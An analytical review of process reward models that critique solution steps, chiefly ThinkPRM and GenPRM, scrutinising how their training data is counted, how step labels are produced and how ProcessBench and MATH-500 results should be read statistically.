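# Data efficiency of generative reasoning verifiers trained on small sets of step labels

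## Step-level verifiers, their labels and the claim

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that scores each step of a solution. It is one kind of verifier, a model that checks another model's work. A simpler kind, the outcome reward model, gives the whole solution a single score. Most research on PRMs deals with mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and written solutions are already divided into steps. Developers use the scores to choose among finished attempts at a problem or to steer an attempt in progress.

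Training a process reward model (PRM) requires step labels, which mark whether each step of a solution is correct. Step labels are harder to find than final answers, so a method that needs fewer of them is useful. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, each trained a PRM to write a critique of a step before giving its verdict. Their models, ThinkPRM and GenPRM, reportedly match or beat classifiers trained on 10 to 100 times more data. However, the two papers use different units to count data, and the ratio depends heavily on the unit.

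### What a PRM does with a solution

Take a small problem. A teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 18 pencils and packs the rest into bags of 6. How many bags does she fill? A model answers:

1. 5 × 12 = 60 pencils.
2. 60 − 18 = 48 pencils remain.
3. 48 ÷ 6 = 8 bags.

Step 2 is wrong. There are 42 pencils left, which fill 7 bags. Step 3 is harder to label because it divides correctly but starts from the wrong number. The usual solution is to find the first wrong step and ignore the steps after it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) supervised its PRM only up to the first wrong step, and *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) built its test set on the same rule.

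Suppose a PRM gives the three steps scores of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60. Comparing whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives 0.06 here, and read the product as the probability that every step is correct. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest score, 0.10.

In best-of-N, a generator samples N solutions and the verifier's scores decide which answer to return. If a second attempt at the pencil problem scores 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97, its product is 0.90 and that attempt is selected. Khalifa and colleagues mostly use a variant that adds up the scores of all solutions sharing a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total, so several solutions with middling scores ending in 7 can outweigh one high-scoring solution ending in 8.

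Guided beam search uses the PRM earlier. The generator proposes several possible next steps, the PRM scores each partial solution, and the search extends only the few best. With a good PRM, the search would drop the branch with 48 pencils in it before the generator divides by 6. Scoring mistakes also do more harm, because the search can't recover a sound partial solution after discarding it.

### The classifier and the critic

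Zhao and colleagues set out the two designs, and a third one in between, in a common notation. Let $s_t$ be the problem together with the steps before step $t$, let $a_t$ be step $t$ itself, and let $r_t$ be its label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. A discriminative PRM is a classifier. It maps $s_t$ and $a_t$ to a number $r_\psi(s_t, a_t)$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

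$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\psi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t \log r_\psi(s_t,a_t) + (1-r_t)\log\bigl(1-r_\psi(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\right].$$

The second step of the pencil solution has label 0, so only the right-hand term of the loss counts. A score of 0.10 gives a loss of −log 0.90, about 0.11, while a score of 0.90 would give about 2.3. Each training example contains a problem, the solution so far, the current step and a one-bit label. The classifier needs little compute at test time because it scores every step in one pass over the solution.

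The in-between design keeps the language model's ordinary output and trains it to write "Yes" or "No" after each step. Its score is the probability of the first word:

$$\hat r_t = r_\psi(\text{Yes} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

A training example here contains no more information than the classifier's; the label is just written as a word instead of a bit. The two approaches differ little in practice. Lightman and colleagues already had their PRM predict a single token per step, and *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) still trains on two label words and takes the minimum over steps.

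A generative PRM in the sense that matters for the claim writes a critique $v_t$ first. Let $h_t$ stand for what it has to go on at that point: $s_t$, $a_t$ and its own critiques of the earlier steps. Then

$$\hat r_t = r_\psi(\text{Yes} \mid h_t, v_t), \qquad v_t \sim r_\psi(\cdot \mid h_t).$$

In the right-hand part, the model samples its critique of step $t$ given $h_t$. The left-hand part is the probability of "Yes" after the model has written that critique. For the pencil solution, the model might calculate in its critique that 60 − 18 is 42, which should make "Yes" very unlikely. Because the critique is sampled, a second run can give a different score.

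The training example therefore contains the problem, the steps, the earlier critiques, a critique of the current step and the verdict, and the model learns to reproduce the critique and verdict word by word. ThinkPRM instead uses one long critique that goes through the whole solution and marks each step. Either way, an example contains far more text than a one-bit label. Another model wrote that text, so part of what the PRM learns comes from that model and is not included in a count of labels.

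### Where step labels come from

Step labels originally came from people. PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, contains human labels for the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After they removed quality-control items and steps that labellers could not finish, about 800,000 labels remained, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution.

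Human labels cost so much that the team could not afford to repeat the collection under different strategies, so it compared strategies using labels from its largest PRM instead. For about 95% of the data, labellers saw solutions that the current PRM had rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, and only 14.2% of the solutions in the full set end in a correct answer. The team estimated, again using PRM labels, that choosing solutions this way is about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random ones. PRM800K is therefore a strong baseline for comparisons of data efficiency, and two sets with the same number of labels may differ in how much information they hold.

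Human labels contain mistakes as well. PRM800K's labellers had to agree with the researchers on only 75% of 30 test questions to join the main phase. Annotators disagree more on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and gave them reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed. Among the faulty solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the first three annotators agreed only 47.8% of the time. PRM800K's solutions also all come from one GPT-4-based generator, and models from other families may make other mistakes.

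Monte Carlo labels come from repeated attempts to finish a solution, which replace the human labeller. In the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, a second model, the completer, finishes the solution several times from a given step, and a program compares each resulting answer with the known one. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Using eight continuations per step, the team labelled about 170,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 270,000 solutions to MATH problems.

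No person has to read the solutions, but labeling them takes a lot of computation. Even if every solution had only one step to label, 440,000 solutions would need about 3.5 million continuations. Later methods need fewer. Training needs only the first error, so a binary search can test the middle of a solution and then continue in the half that must contain that error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) credits this saving to an earlier method, OmegaPRM. All of these methods still require problems with known answers.

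The pencil problem shows how these errors arise. Suppose eight continuations start from the faulty second step. Seven divide 48 by 6 and answer 8. In the eighth, the completer recomputes the subtraction and correctly answers 7. The soft label is 0.125, but the hard label is 1, so the wrong step enters the training set as a correct one. The opposite happens on difficult problems, where a correct step gets a 0 because the completer is too weak to finish from it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, attribute both errors to the fact that the method estimates the chance of future success, whereas a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct.

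Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own manual labels on 160 GSM8K steps and found 86% accuracy. This figure may not hold for their training labels, because the test used a 70-billion-parameter completer with four continuations, whereas the training set was built with a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight. Accuracy fell as the number of continuations increased, because there were more false positives. GSM8K is also an easy case for this kind of labelling. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with a correct final answer contain a wrong step, compared with 51.8% in the Omni-MATH portion. On problems like those in Omni-MATH, a correct final answer is therefore poor evidence that the steps are correct. A more recent check outside mathematics suggests a similar error rate to the one Wang and colleagues found. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit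 Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that its researchers corrected 46 of 450 step labels, about 10%, by hand.

The remaining option is to have a capable language model mark the steps. The model reads each solution once, or several times if the developer wants to combine verdicts, and the method can work without known answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) builds its training labels this way, from many independent verifications of every step. A judge model makes mistakes on mathematics beyond its ability, and it tends to approve wrong steps rather than reject correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which Zhang and colleagues used as their labeller, accepted 90.9% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench but located the first error in only 36.6% of the faulty ones.

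Untrained judges have practical faults too. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words of the instruction could shift a judge's score by 3 to 4 points, and that some judgments gave no usable verdict because the model looped or started solving the problem itself. Outside mathematics, "correct" may not be well defined. *PRO-Step* (2026), which presents a PRM for models that search for documents before answering, reports 84% agreement with its judge's step labels in a manual check of 50 trajectories. In a separate audit with a frontier model, chance-corrected agreement was 0.82 on steps that gave an answer and 0.12 on steps that only reasoned.

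### The ProcessBench score

Much of the evidence in this field comes down to one number, the F1 score on ProcessBench. The test set has 3,400 solutions, by twelve different models, to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For every solution the verifier must either name the first wrong step or declare that there is none. Zheng and colleagues compute two accuracies, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ on the faulty solutions, where only the exact location of the first error counts, and $A_{\text{correct}}$ on the sound ones. F1 is their harmonic mean:

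$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_{\text{wrong}}\,A_{\text{correct}}}{A_{\text{wrong}} + A_{\text{correct}}}.$$

A verifier that finds the first error in 60% of faulty solutions and accepts 90% of correct ones scores 100 × (2 × 0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 + 0.9) = 72, compared with a plain average of 75. This difference grows as the gap between the two accuracies widens, and a verifier that accepts every solution scores 0. Published averages usually weight the four subsets equally.

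A PRM that outputs scores needs a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5. For two of the PRMs they tested, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K subset. A difference of a few points between two PRMs may reflect the choice of threshold.

Best-of-N checks only the final answer, so it cannot replace this test. A PRM is not penalized for accepting bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect when their classifier trained on Monte Carlo labels scored slightly higher than one trained on human labels on best-of-8, but far lower on ProcessBench.

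### What the claim counts

"Training data" can mean at least six things here: problems, solutions, critiques, step labels on the data the developer kept, step labels used to decide what to keep, and continuations sampled to make labels. Headline claims can easily omit the last two. The table lists ThinkPRM alongside GenPRM and DiscPRM, a classifier that Khalifa and colleagues trained from the same base model as ThinkPRM for comparison.

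| Quantity | ThinkPRM | DiscPRM | GenPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | at most 1,000 | up to 12,000 | up to 7,500 |
| Solutions | at most 1,000 | 98,000 | about 23,000 |
| Critiques | 1,000 | none | one for each step of those solutions |
| Step labels kept | about 8,000 | 712,000 | one for each step of those solutions |
| Step labels consulted in filtering | 8,000, plus any behind rejected critiques | none | labels on about 47,000 solutions |
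| Continuations per labelled step | none | none | 32 to 128 |

ThinkPRM's claim to data efficiency holds when measured in step labels. DiscPRM had 89 times as many, and at least 98 times as many solutions. However, Khalifa and colleagues sampled critiques and kept only those whose verdicts matched the PRM800K labels, and the figure of 8,000 counts only the labels on the critiques they kept. If every critique of a solution failed, that solution's labels were used in filtering but not counted.

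Zhao and colleagues describe GenPRM's 23,000 items as problems, but they started from 7,500 problems, so the items are almost certainly solutions. They discarded about 51% of the data in filtering, which implies that they had about 47,000 solutions beforehand. Even if each solution had only one step to label, labelling them all at 32 continuations per step would have taken about 1.5 million continuations.

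Their comparison table lists 264,000 "samples" for a classifier trained on PRM800K, 11 times GenPRM's number. But Lightman and colleagues count 75,000 solutions in that dataset, and Khalifa and colleagues count 98,000. Counted in solutions, GenPRM's data advantage over PRM800K shrinks to a factor of three or four, while its advantage over Math-Shepherd, which has roughly 440,000 solutions, stays near 19.

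The claim is that a PRM which writes critiques needs fewer step labels in its final training set than a classifier does to reach the same level of verification performance. A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same pool of labelled solutions, one as a classifier and the other to write critiques, each at several label counts. The result would be the ratio of the labels they need to reach equal F1. Khalifa and colleagues come fairly close, since they trained DiscPRM on 1,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 98,000 solutions, but only ThinkPRM's examples were filtered and only ThinkPRM uses extra computation for each verdict. Zhao and colleagues carried out another part of the test by training a "Yes"/"No" model on the same 23,000 items without the critiques.

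The test also needs the untrained base model, prompted as a judge, as a baseline. If that judge already matches the classifier, the critic needs no labels to do so, and the ratio no longer measures how much a label helps.

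## ThinkPRM: a verifier trained on 8,000 step labels

Khalifa and colleagues made ThinkPRM by fine-tuning reasoning models on 1,000 critiques of model-written solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote the critiques, and each critique matches PRM800K's human labels at every step. The researchers compared ThinkPRM with DiscPRM, a classifier they trained from the same base models. In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, they still claim that ThinkPRM outperforms discriminative PRMs while using only 1% of PRM800K's labels.

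### Writing and filtering the critiques

Each item in PRM800K's training split contains a problem, a solution prefix (the first few steps of a solution, or all of them) and human labels for those steps. The team sampled four critiques of each prefix from QwQ-32B-Preview at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic, so the four were probably similar. They prompted the model to critique each step in order, give a boxed verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" after each one, and stop at the first incorrect step.

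A critique had to pass three checks. A program had to find a verdict for every step, all the verdicts had to match the human labels, and the text could not exceed 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

The label check is strict because a single wrong verdict disqualifies the whole critique. If a model judged 90% of steps correctly and its mistakes were independent, 43% of its critiques of eight-step solutions would pass. Khalifa and colleagues stopped collecting critiques at 1,000, roughly balanced between correct and incorrect solutions. They then standardized the notation, deleted everything after the last verdict and added the markers that separate a model's reasoning from its answer.

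One training example asks for the area of a square with a perimeter of 32 feet. The solution takes seven steps and the critique approves them all. Here is a shortened version:

| Step of the solution | Critique | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The perimeter is four times one side | True of any square, so P = 4s | correct |
| 3. s = 32/4 = 8 | The division is right | correct |
| 5. The area is 8² = 64 | The formula and the result are right | correct |
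| 7. The answer is 64 ft² | This gives the area correctly | correct |
| Whole solution | | yes |

The full set looks like this:

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Critiques | 1,000 |
| Distinct problems | 869 |
| Correct / incorrect solutions | 486 / 514 |
| Steps labelled correct | 7,474 (92.3%) |
| Steps labelled incorrect | 625 (7.7%) |
| Steps per prefix | 9.5 on average, from 1 to 53 |
| Tokens per critique | 1,037 on average, from 207 to 3,669 |

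ThinkPRM was trained on 8,099 step labels, 1.1% of the 712,000 used to train DiscPRM. The training set is balanced between correct and incorrect solutions, but most of its steps are correct, so a verifier that approved every step would be right 92% of the time.

At 9.5 steps per prefix, there should be about 9,500 labels. The instruction to stop at the first wrong step probably explains most of the shortfall, since later steps would have no verdict. Some critiques must have continued past that step, because the 514 incorrect solutions contain 625 steps marked incorrect.

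ThinkPRM's training set contains far fewer human judgments than DiscPRM's, but more tokens for the model to predict. Fine-tuning trains ThinkPRM to predict every token in its critiques, about 1.04 million in total. DiscPRM predicts one token per labelled step, or 712,000 in one pass over PRM800K. Many of the critique tokens, however, are routine phrases that carry little information about mathematics.

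### Labels behind the rejected critiques

The figure of 8,099 excludes the labels of any prefix whose four critiques all failed. A larger run gives a rough idea of how many were excluded. Khalifa and colleagues applied the same procedure to all of PRM800K and kept 65,000 critiques. Four critiques for each of 98,000 solutions would make 392,000, so about one in six passed.

The number of prefixes needed to get 1,000 passing critiques depends on how similar the four attempts at each prefix are. If the attempts pass or fail independently and every passing critique is kept, about 1,500 prefixes are enough. If all four pass or fail together and only one critique per prefix is kept, about 6,000 are needed. The low temperature and the 869 distinct problems are some evidence for the higher figure.

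At eight labels per prefix, the team would have consulted between 12,000 and 48,000 labels. DiscPRM's 712,000 would then be 15 to 59 times as many, instead of 88. This estimate assumes the same pass rate in both runs and ignores the balancing of correct and incorrect solutions, which could only raise the number of labels consulted. ThinkPRM still used far fewer labels than DiscPRM, but a developer who had to buy them would pay for every label consulted.

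### Training and scoring

The base models are R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Qwen models on the output of its reasoning model R1, so they already wrote long chains of reasoning before Khalifa and colleagues trained them. For a problem $x$, a solution prefix $y$ and a critique with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_m$, fine-tuning minimises the usual language-modelling loss:

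$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(c_i \mid x, y, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

The human labels do not appear in this formula. They affect training only by deciding which critiques enter the set.

For the 14-billion-parameter model, the team used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Three passes over the 1,000 critiques took an hour and a half on one A100 GPU. That is about 190 updates at a batch size of 16, compared with about 12,000 for DiscPRM-14B's single pass over PRM800K at a batch size of 8. The method worked less well on QwQ-32B-Preview, which still gave a relatively high share of invalid judgments after five passes. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that full fine-tuning would fix this, but they lacked the compute to try it.

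To score a solution, ThinkPRM writes a critique of up to 8,192 tokens. A program then adds the question "Is the solution correct?" and reads the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "no" 0.90, the score is 0.0625. ThinkPRM's verdicts on individual steps affect the score only because they appear in the text before the question. The same procedure scores partial solutions during a search.

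DiscPRM predicts "+" or "−" after each step, and the team used its score for the last step as the score of the whole solution. Earlier work on search had used this rule, but it may be a poor fit for a classifier trained on PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues supervised their PRM only up to the first mistake, and a classifier trained that way never learns how to score the steps after that mistake. For the faulty pencil solution, the last-step score is 0.60, while the product of the step scores is 0.06 and their minimum is 0.10. The last-step rule could therefore make DiscPRM look worse than it is in best-of-N. The rule should matter less in beam search, where the PRM scores each step when it is still the last one.

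### The comparison with DiscPRM

To measure data efficiency, Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM-14B on 500 and 1,000 critiques, which correspond to roughly 4,000 and 8,000 step labels. They compared these models with versions of DiscPRM-14B trained on up to 98,000 labelled solutions, and they report that ThinkPRM's performance scales substantially better with far fewer labels. The 15-point F1 lead over DiscPRM-14B that they report on ProcessBench comes from a separate test on 200 Omni-MATH problems, in which ThinkPRM rechecked its own critiques. They attribute the better scaling primarily to the underlying model's ability to generate text and reason, which ThinkPRM uses to write critiques and DiscPRM, as a classifier, does not use.

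They also tested whether the verifiers help a generator find correct answers, using problems from MATH-500 (a test set of 500 problems drawn from MATH) and the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). In best-of-N on MATH-500, with solutions written by Qwen-2.5-14B, ThinkPRM's accuracy was higher than or comparable to DiscPRM's at every number of samples. The team reports the same trend on AIME with a 32-billion-parameter generator.

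The beam search experiments used smaller models because the search is slow. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated four candidate next steps per beam, for up to 20 steps, and the most common final answer among the beams was taken as the result. ThinkPRM-1.5B beat DiscPRM by about 5 percentage points and also beat its untrained base model used as a judge.

### How much 100 problems can show

To save compute, the team ran its MATH-500 experiments on 100 of the 500 problems. A lead of 5 points is therefore a lead of five problems. If a method solves 75% of such problems, the standard error of its accuracy is

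$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{100}} \approx 0.043,$$

or 4.3 points. For the difference between two independent methods with similar accuracy, it is about 6.1 points, which is more than the reported lead.

The two verifiers worked on the same problems, however, and a paired comparison can be tighter. Let $b$ be the number of problems that only the ThinkPRM run solves, $c$ the number that only the DiscPRM run solves, and $n$ the number of problems. The standard error of the difference is then

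$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The standard error of the difference is 2.2 points if ThinkPRM solves five problems that DiscPRM misses and DiscPRM solves none that ThinkPRM misses. It is 3.8 points if the split is ten to five. An exact sign test gives two-sided p-values of 0.06 and 0.30 for these splits, so even the split most favourable to ThinkPRM is not significant at the conventional 0.05 level.

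ThinkPRM also did well at several sampling budgets and with different generators, which makes a fluke less likely. But the budgets share the same 100 problems, so an advantage on a few of them can raise its score at every budget. AIME adds little precision because the 2024 exams have only 30 problems in total, which gives a standard error of 8.4 points at 30% accuracy.

The same caution applies to the finding that ThinkPRM helps most on harder problems (levels 3 to 5 in MATH). With 100 problems spread over five difficulty levels, each level has about 20, so a single problem changes the accuracy at its level by about 5 percentage points. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, a later paper discussed below, also uses 100 problems from MATH-500.

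ProcessBench is much larger, with 1,000 solutions in each of the two subsets for which the team reports scores, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. At an F1 near 80, the standard error on a full subset is roughly 2 points. The 15-point lead comes from only 200 Omni-MATH problems, where the standard error is 4 to 5 points for each verifier and 6 to 7 for the difference between two independent verifiers. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, but ThinkPRM's extra rounds of checking may account for part of it.

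### A different F1 score

Standard ProcessBench scores depend on whether the verifier locates the first wrong step, and later work follows this rule. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), for example, reports accuracy separately for faulty and correct solutions. Khalifa and colleagues appear to have scored an easier task, giving a yes/no verdict on the whole solution.

ThinkPRM's scoring procedure suggests that F1 is computed on verdicts about whole solutions, since it ends in one probability of "yes" for the entire solution. The paper's table of prompts for untrained judges also suggests this, because it gives F1 scores for a prompt whose final output is a single yes or no, which cannot show whether the judge found the right step.

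The random baselines provide a numerical check. Khalifa and colleagues give them as 39.1 on OlympiadBench and 32.7 on Omni-MATH. In ProcessBench, 339 of the 1,000 OlympiadBench solutions are correct throughout, as are 241 of the 1,000 from Omni-MATH. Suppose a verifier flips a coin for each solution, and the F1 is the ordinary one from binary classification, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with "correct solution" as the positive class. On OlympiadBench the expected precision is 0.339 and the recall 0.5, so

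$$F_1 \approx \frac{2 \times 0.339 \times 0.5}{0.339 + 0.5} \approx 0.404.$$

The same calculation for Omni-MATH gives 0.325. Both values are close to the reported baselines, and the differences are small enough to come from the randomness of a single run. A coin flip could not score this high under the standard definition, which also requires locating the error. If the coin flip decided only between yes and no, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies would be 50 on both subsets.

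A verifier that rejects the pencil solution because of step 3, when the mistake is in step 2, fails the standard test but gets full credit on the whole-solution version. A verifier that accepts every solution scores 0 on the standard test, but on the whole-solution version it scores about 51 on OlympiadBench and 39 on Omni-MATH.

ThinkPRM-1.5B scores 76.3 on OlympiadBench and 75.7 on Omni-MATH, but these are not standard scores, so they should not be compared directly with those of other verifiers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong classifier from Zhang and colleagues, has standard scores of 67.5 and 66.3, as *SCAN* (2025) reports. A direct comparison would misleadingly suggest that ThinkPRM-1.5B beats this classifier by about 9 points with a fifth of the parameters.

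That gap does not establish whether ThinkPRM-1.5B or Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is better at judging whole solutions. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts 85.5% of the correct solutions and finds the first error in 55.7% of the faulty ones. *SCAN* does not report how often it rejects a faulty solution but names the wrong step. If it accepted every faulty solution whose first error it missed, its whole-solution F1 would be 63. If it rejected all of those solutions but named the wrong step, its F1 would be 92. ThinkPRM-1.5B's F1 of 76.3 lies between these limits.

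*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists scores of 67.6 on OlympiadBench and 72.3 on Omni-MATH for RefCritic-R1-14B, a critic built on the same base model as ThinkPRM-14B but with its own training recipe. These figures show that a critic built on this base model can score around 70 on the standard test, though ThinkPRM-14B's own scores could differ.

| Verifier | What the F1 scores | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
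|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkPRM-1.5B | apparently a yes/no verdict | 76.3 | 75.7 |
| RefCritic-R1-14B | location of the first error | 67.6 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | location of the first error | 67.5 | 66.3 |

ThinkPRM's lead over DiscPRM still holds despite this problem if the team scored both models in the same way. But the lead supports only the narrower claim that ThinkPRM, trained on far fewer labels, is better at telling correct solutions from faulty ones. It is not evidence that ThinkPRM is also better at finding the faulty step, which is the task step labels should help with most.

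Independent researchers have begun to use ThinkPRM as a baseline. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) includes it as the generative PRM in a study that uses ProcessBench and PRMBench, another test of step-level judgments. But the study does not include DiscPRM as a baseline, so it does not repeat the comparison that the claim of data efficiency depends on. A replication would run both models on the standard task.

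### Other classifiers

Khalifa and colleagues also compared ThinkPRM-1.5B with two PRMs from other groups, RLHFlow-Deepseek-PRM and Math-Shepherd-PRM. Both are larger than ThinkPRM-1.5B and were trained on orders of magnitude more data. In beam search on the 100 MATH-500 problems, ThinkPRM beat the RLHFlow model, the better of the two, by more than 7 points with 16 beams. Whether that lead is statistically significant depends again on how many problems ThinkPRM won and lost. Seven wins and no losses would give a p-value of 0.016 in the sign test, while eleven wins and four losses would give 0.12.

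Math-Shepherd-PRM is a weak baseline. *FreePRM* (2025) lists its average standard score on ProcessBench as 31.5, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model prompted as a critic, averages 52.2. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which averages 73.5 according to *SCAN*, would have been a much stronger baseline. Khalifa and colleagues included that model only in their coding experiment, which is outside its training domain. Their mathematics results therefore do not show how ThinkPRM compares with one of the best classifiers of its time.

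DiscPRM probably falls short of what a classifier can achieve. *GPRM* (2026) reports the standard scores of another classifier trained on PRM800K, built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It averages 56.5, with 50.7 on OlympiadBench and 44.3 on Omni-MATH. On the OlympiadBench subset, it accepts 87.3% of correct solutions but finds the first error in only 35.7% of faulty ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from the same family of base models, averages 17 points more. *SCAN* lists about 1.5 million training samples for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, labelled using Monte Carlo estimates and a stronger model's judgments, and 264,000 human-labelled samples for the PRM800K classifier.

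DiscPRM is still the right baseline for testing data efficiency, because it shares ThinkPRM's base model and source of labels. For a developer choosing a verifier, the relevant comparison is with the best available classifier, however many labels it was trained on, since someone else has already paid for those labels.

### Extreme scores and early verdicts

Khalifa and colleagues describe two weaknesses in ThinkPRM's judgments, besides the extra computation needed to write critiques. One is overconfidence. The model's scores, which are based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after a critique, tend to cluster near 0 and 1.

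This limits how useful the scores are in best-of-N. Suppose ThinkPRM gives five of eight solutions a score of about 0.99 and the other three about 0.01. Adding up the scores for each final answer then amounts to a majority vote among the five. If only the top-scoring solution is selected, as in the AIME experiment, tiny differences among the five high scores decide the outcome. Averaging the scores from several critiques of the same solution can produce intermediate values, because the critiques sometimes disagree.

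The other weakness is what the team calls step label interference. ThinkPRM writes its verdicts in order, and each becomes part of the input for the next, so after marking one step incorrect it is more likely to mark the following steps incorrect too. This does little additional harm on the standard ProcessBench task, where only the first step marked incorrect counts. It does more harm when that first mark is a false alarm and someone wants to use the later verdicts, for example to see which parts of a long solution are sound. DiscPRM does not feed its verdicts back into its input, so a wrong verdict on one step cannot influence the next in this way.

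## GenPRM: 23,000 critiques built from Monte Carlo labels

Zhao and colleagues built GenPRM's training set without human step labels. They estimated the labels from sampled continuations, had a reasoning model write critiques of the steps, and kept only the solutions on which the labels and critiques agreed, leaving 23,000 examples for fine-tuning. The version published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026 reports the same main scores as the 2025 preprint. It calls the 23,000 items "examples" instead of problems, which supports the reading that each item is one labelled solution with several critiques.

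Unlike ThinkPRM, GenPRM can check a step by running a short Python program. It also takes its own earlier critiques as input, so step label interference could affect it too.

### Sampling solutions and continuations

Zhao and colleagues first used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to generate solutions to 7,500 problems from the MATH training set. They started each response with "Step 1:" so that the model would number its steps. Splitting solutions at blank lines, a common alternative, can break a single piece of reasoning into several fragments.

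GenPRM sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem to find both correct and incorrect ones, and dropped the problem if either kind was still missing. This removes only extremely easy or extremely hard problems. A model that solves a problem 99.9% of the time still has an 87% chance of producing at least one wrong solution in 2,048 attempts.

A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, then completed each solution many times from every step. The number of continuations depended on how often the problem could be solved from scratch:

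| Success rate from the bare problem | Continuations per step |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 128 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 64 |
| 0.9 or higher | 32 |

Hard problems need more continuations because success is rare even after a sound step. Suppose the completer reaches the right answer 5% of the time from such a step. With eight continuations, the number used for Math-Shepherd, there is a 66% chance that all of them fail and the sound step gets an estimated success rate of zero. With 128, the chance is about 0.1%.

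### Labels from relative progress

The older labelling rule passes a step if any continuation succeeds, so it passes more faulty steps as the number of continuations grows. If the completer recovers from a faulty step 5% of the time, for example, the step has a 34% chance of passing with eight continuations and a 96% chance with 64.

Requiring a fixed success rate before labelling a step correct does not fix this. Zhang and colleagues tried cutoffs from 1/8 to 7/8 on 3 million samples, and their classifiers got worse as the cutoff rose. A likely reason is that a fixed cutoff rejects correct steps in hard problems. If the completer solves a problem only 20% of the time from scratch, a cutoff of 0.5 can reject most of the steps in a perfect solution.

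Zhao and colleagues therefore compare the success rate after a step with the rate before it, a method they call relative progress estimation. With $s_t$ and $a_t$ as before, let $MC$ be the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Then

$$P_t = \frac{MC(s_t,a_t)}{MC(s_t)}, \qquad r_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P_t \ge 0.8\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the first step, the denominator is the success rate when starting from the problem alone. Once the success rate reaches 0, GenPRM sets it to 0 for all later steps.

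Suppose the success rate is 0.5 before a step and 0.3 after it. The ratio is 0.6, so the step gets the label "wrong". The older rule would pass it, because 30% of the continuations still succeed. Here are some other cases:

| Rate before the step | Rate after | Ratio | Relative rule | Older rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 | wrong | correct |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.90 | correct | correct |
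| 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.14 | wrong | correct |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | wrong | wrong |

The third row could be the faulty subtraction in the pencil problem, if seven of eight continuations succeed after step 1 and only one succeeds after step 2. The relative rule detects this mistake, which the older rule missed.

However, the ratio still measures the chance of future success, which is what Zhang and colleagues criticised in Monte Carlo labels in general. A correct step that begins a clumsy method may lower the success rate from 0.5 to 0.3, and it would then count as wrong under the rule. Gradual damage can also go undetected. Four consecutive steps with a ratio of 0.85 would all pass, even though together they nearly halve the success rate.

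### Critiques with code and the consensus filter

QwQ-32B generated the critiques. It is the full release of the preview model that generated ThinkPRM's critiques, and it is a much better verifier. Zhao and colleagues list its standard ProcessBench score as 83.7, while Zhang and colleagues report 71.5 for the preview.

For each step, QwQ-32B wrote an analysis in words and a Python script to check it. The team ran the script and gave the output back to the model before it reached a verdict. In the pencil problem, the script might compute 60 − 18 and print 42. If the model had accepted 48 in its analysis, it could then correct itself. Zhao and colleagues observed such corrections.

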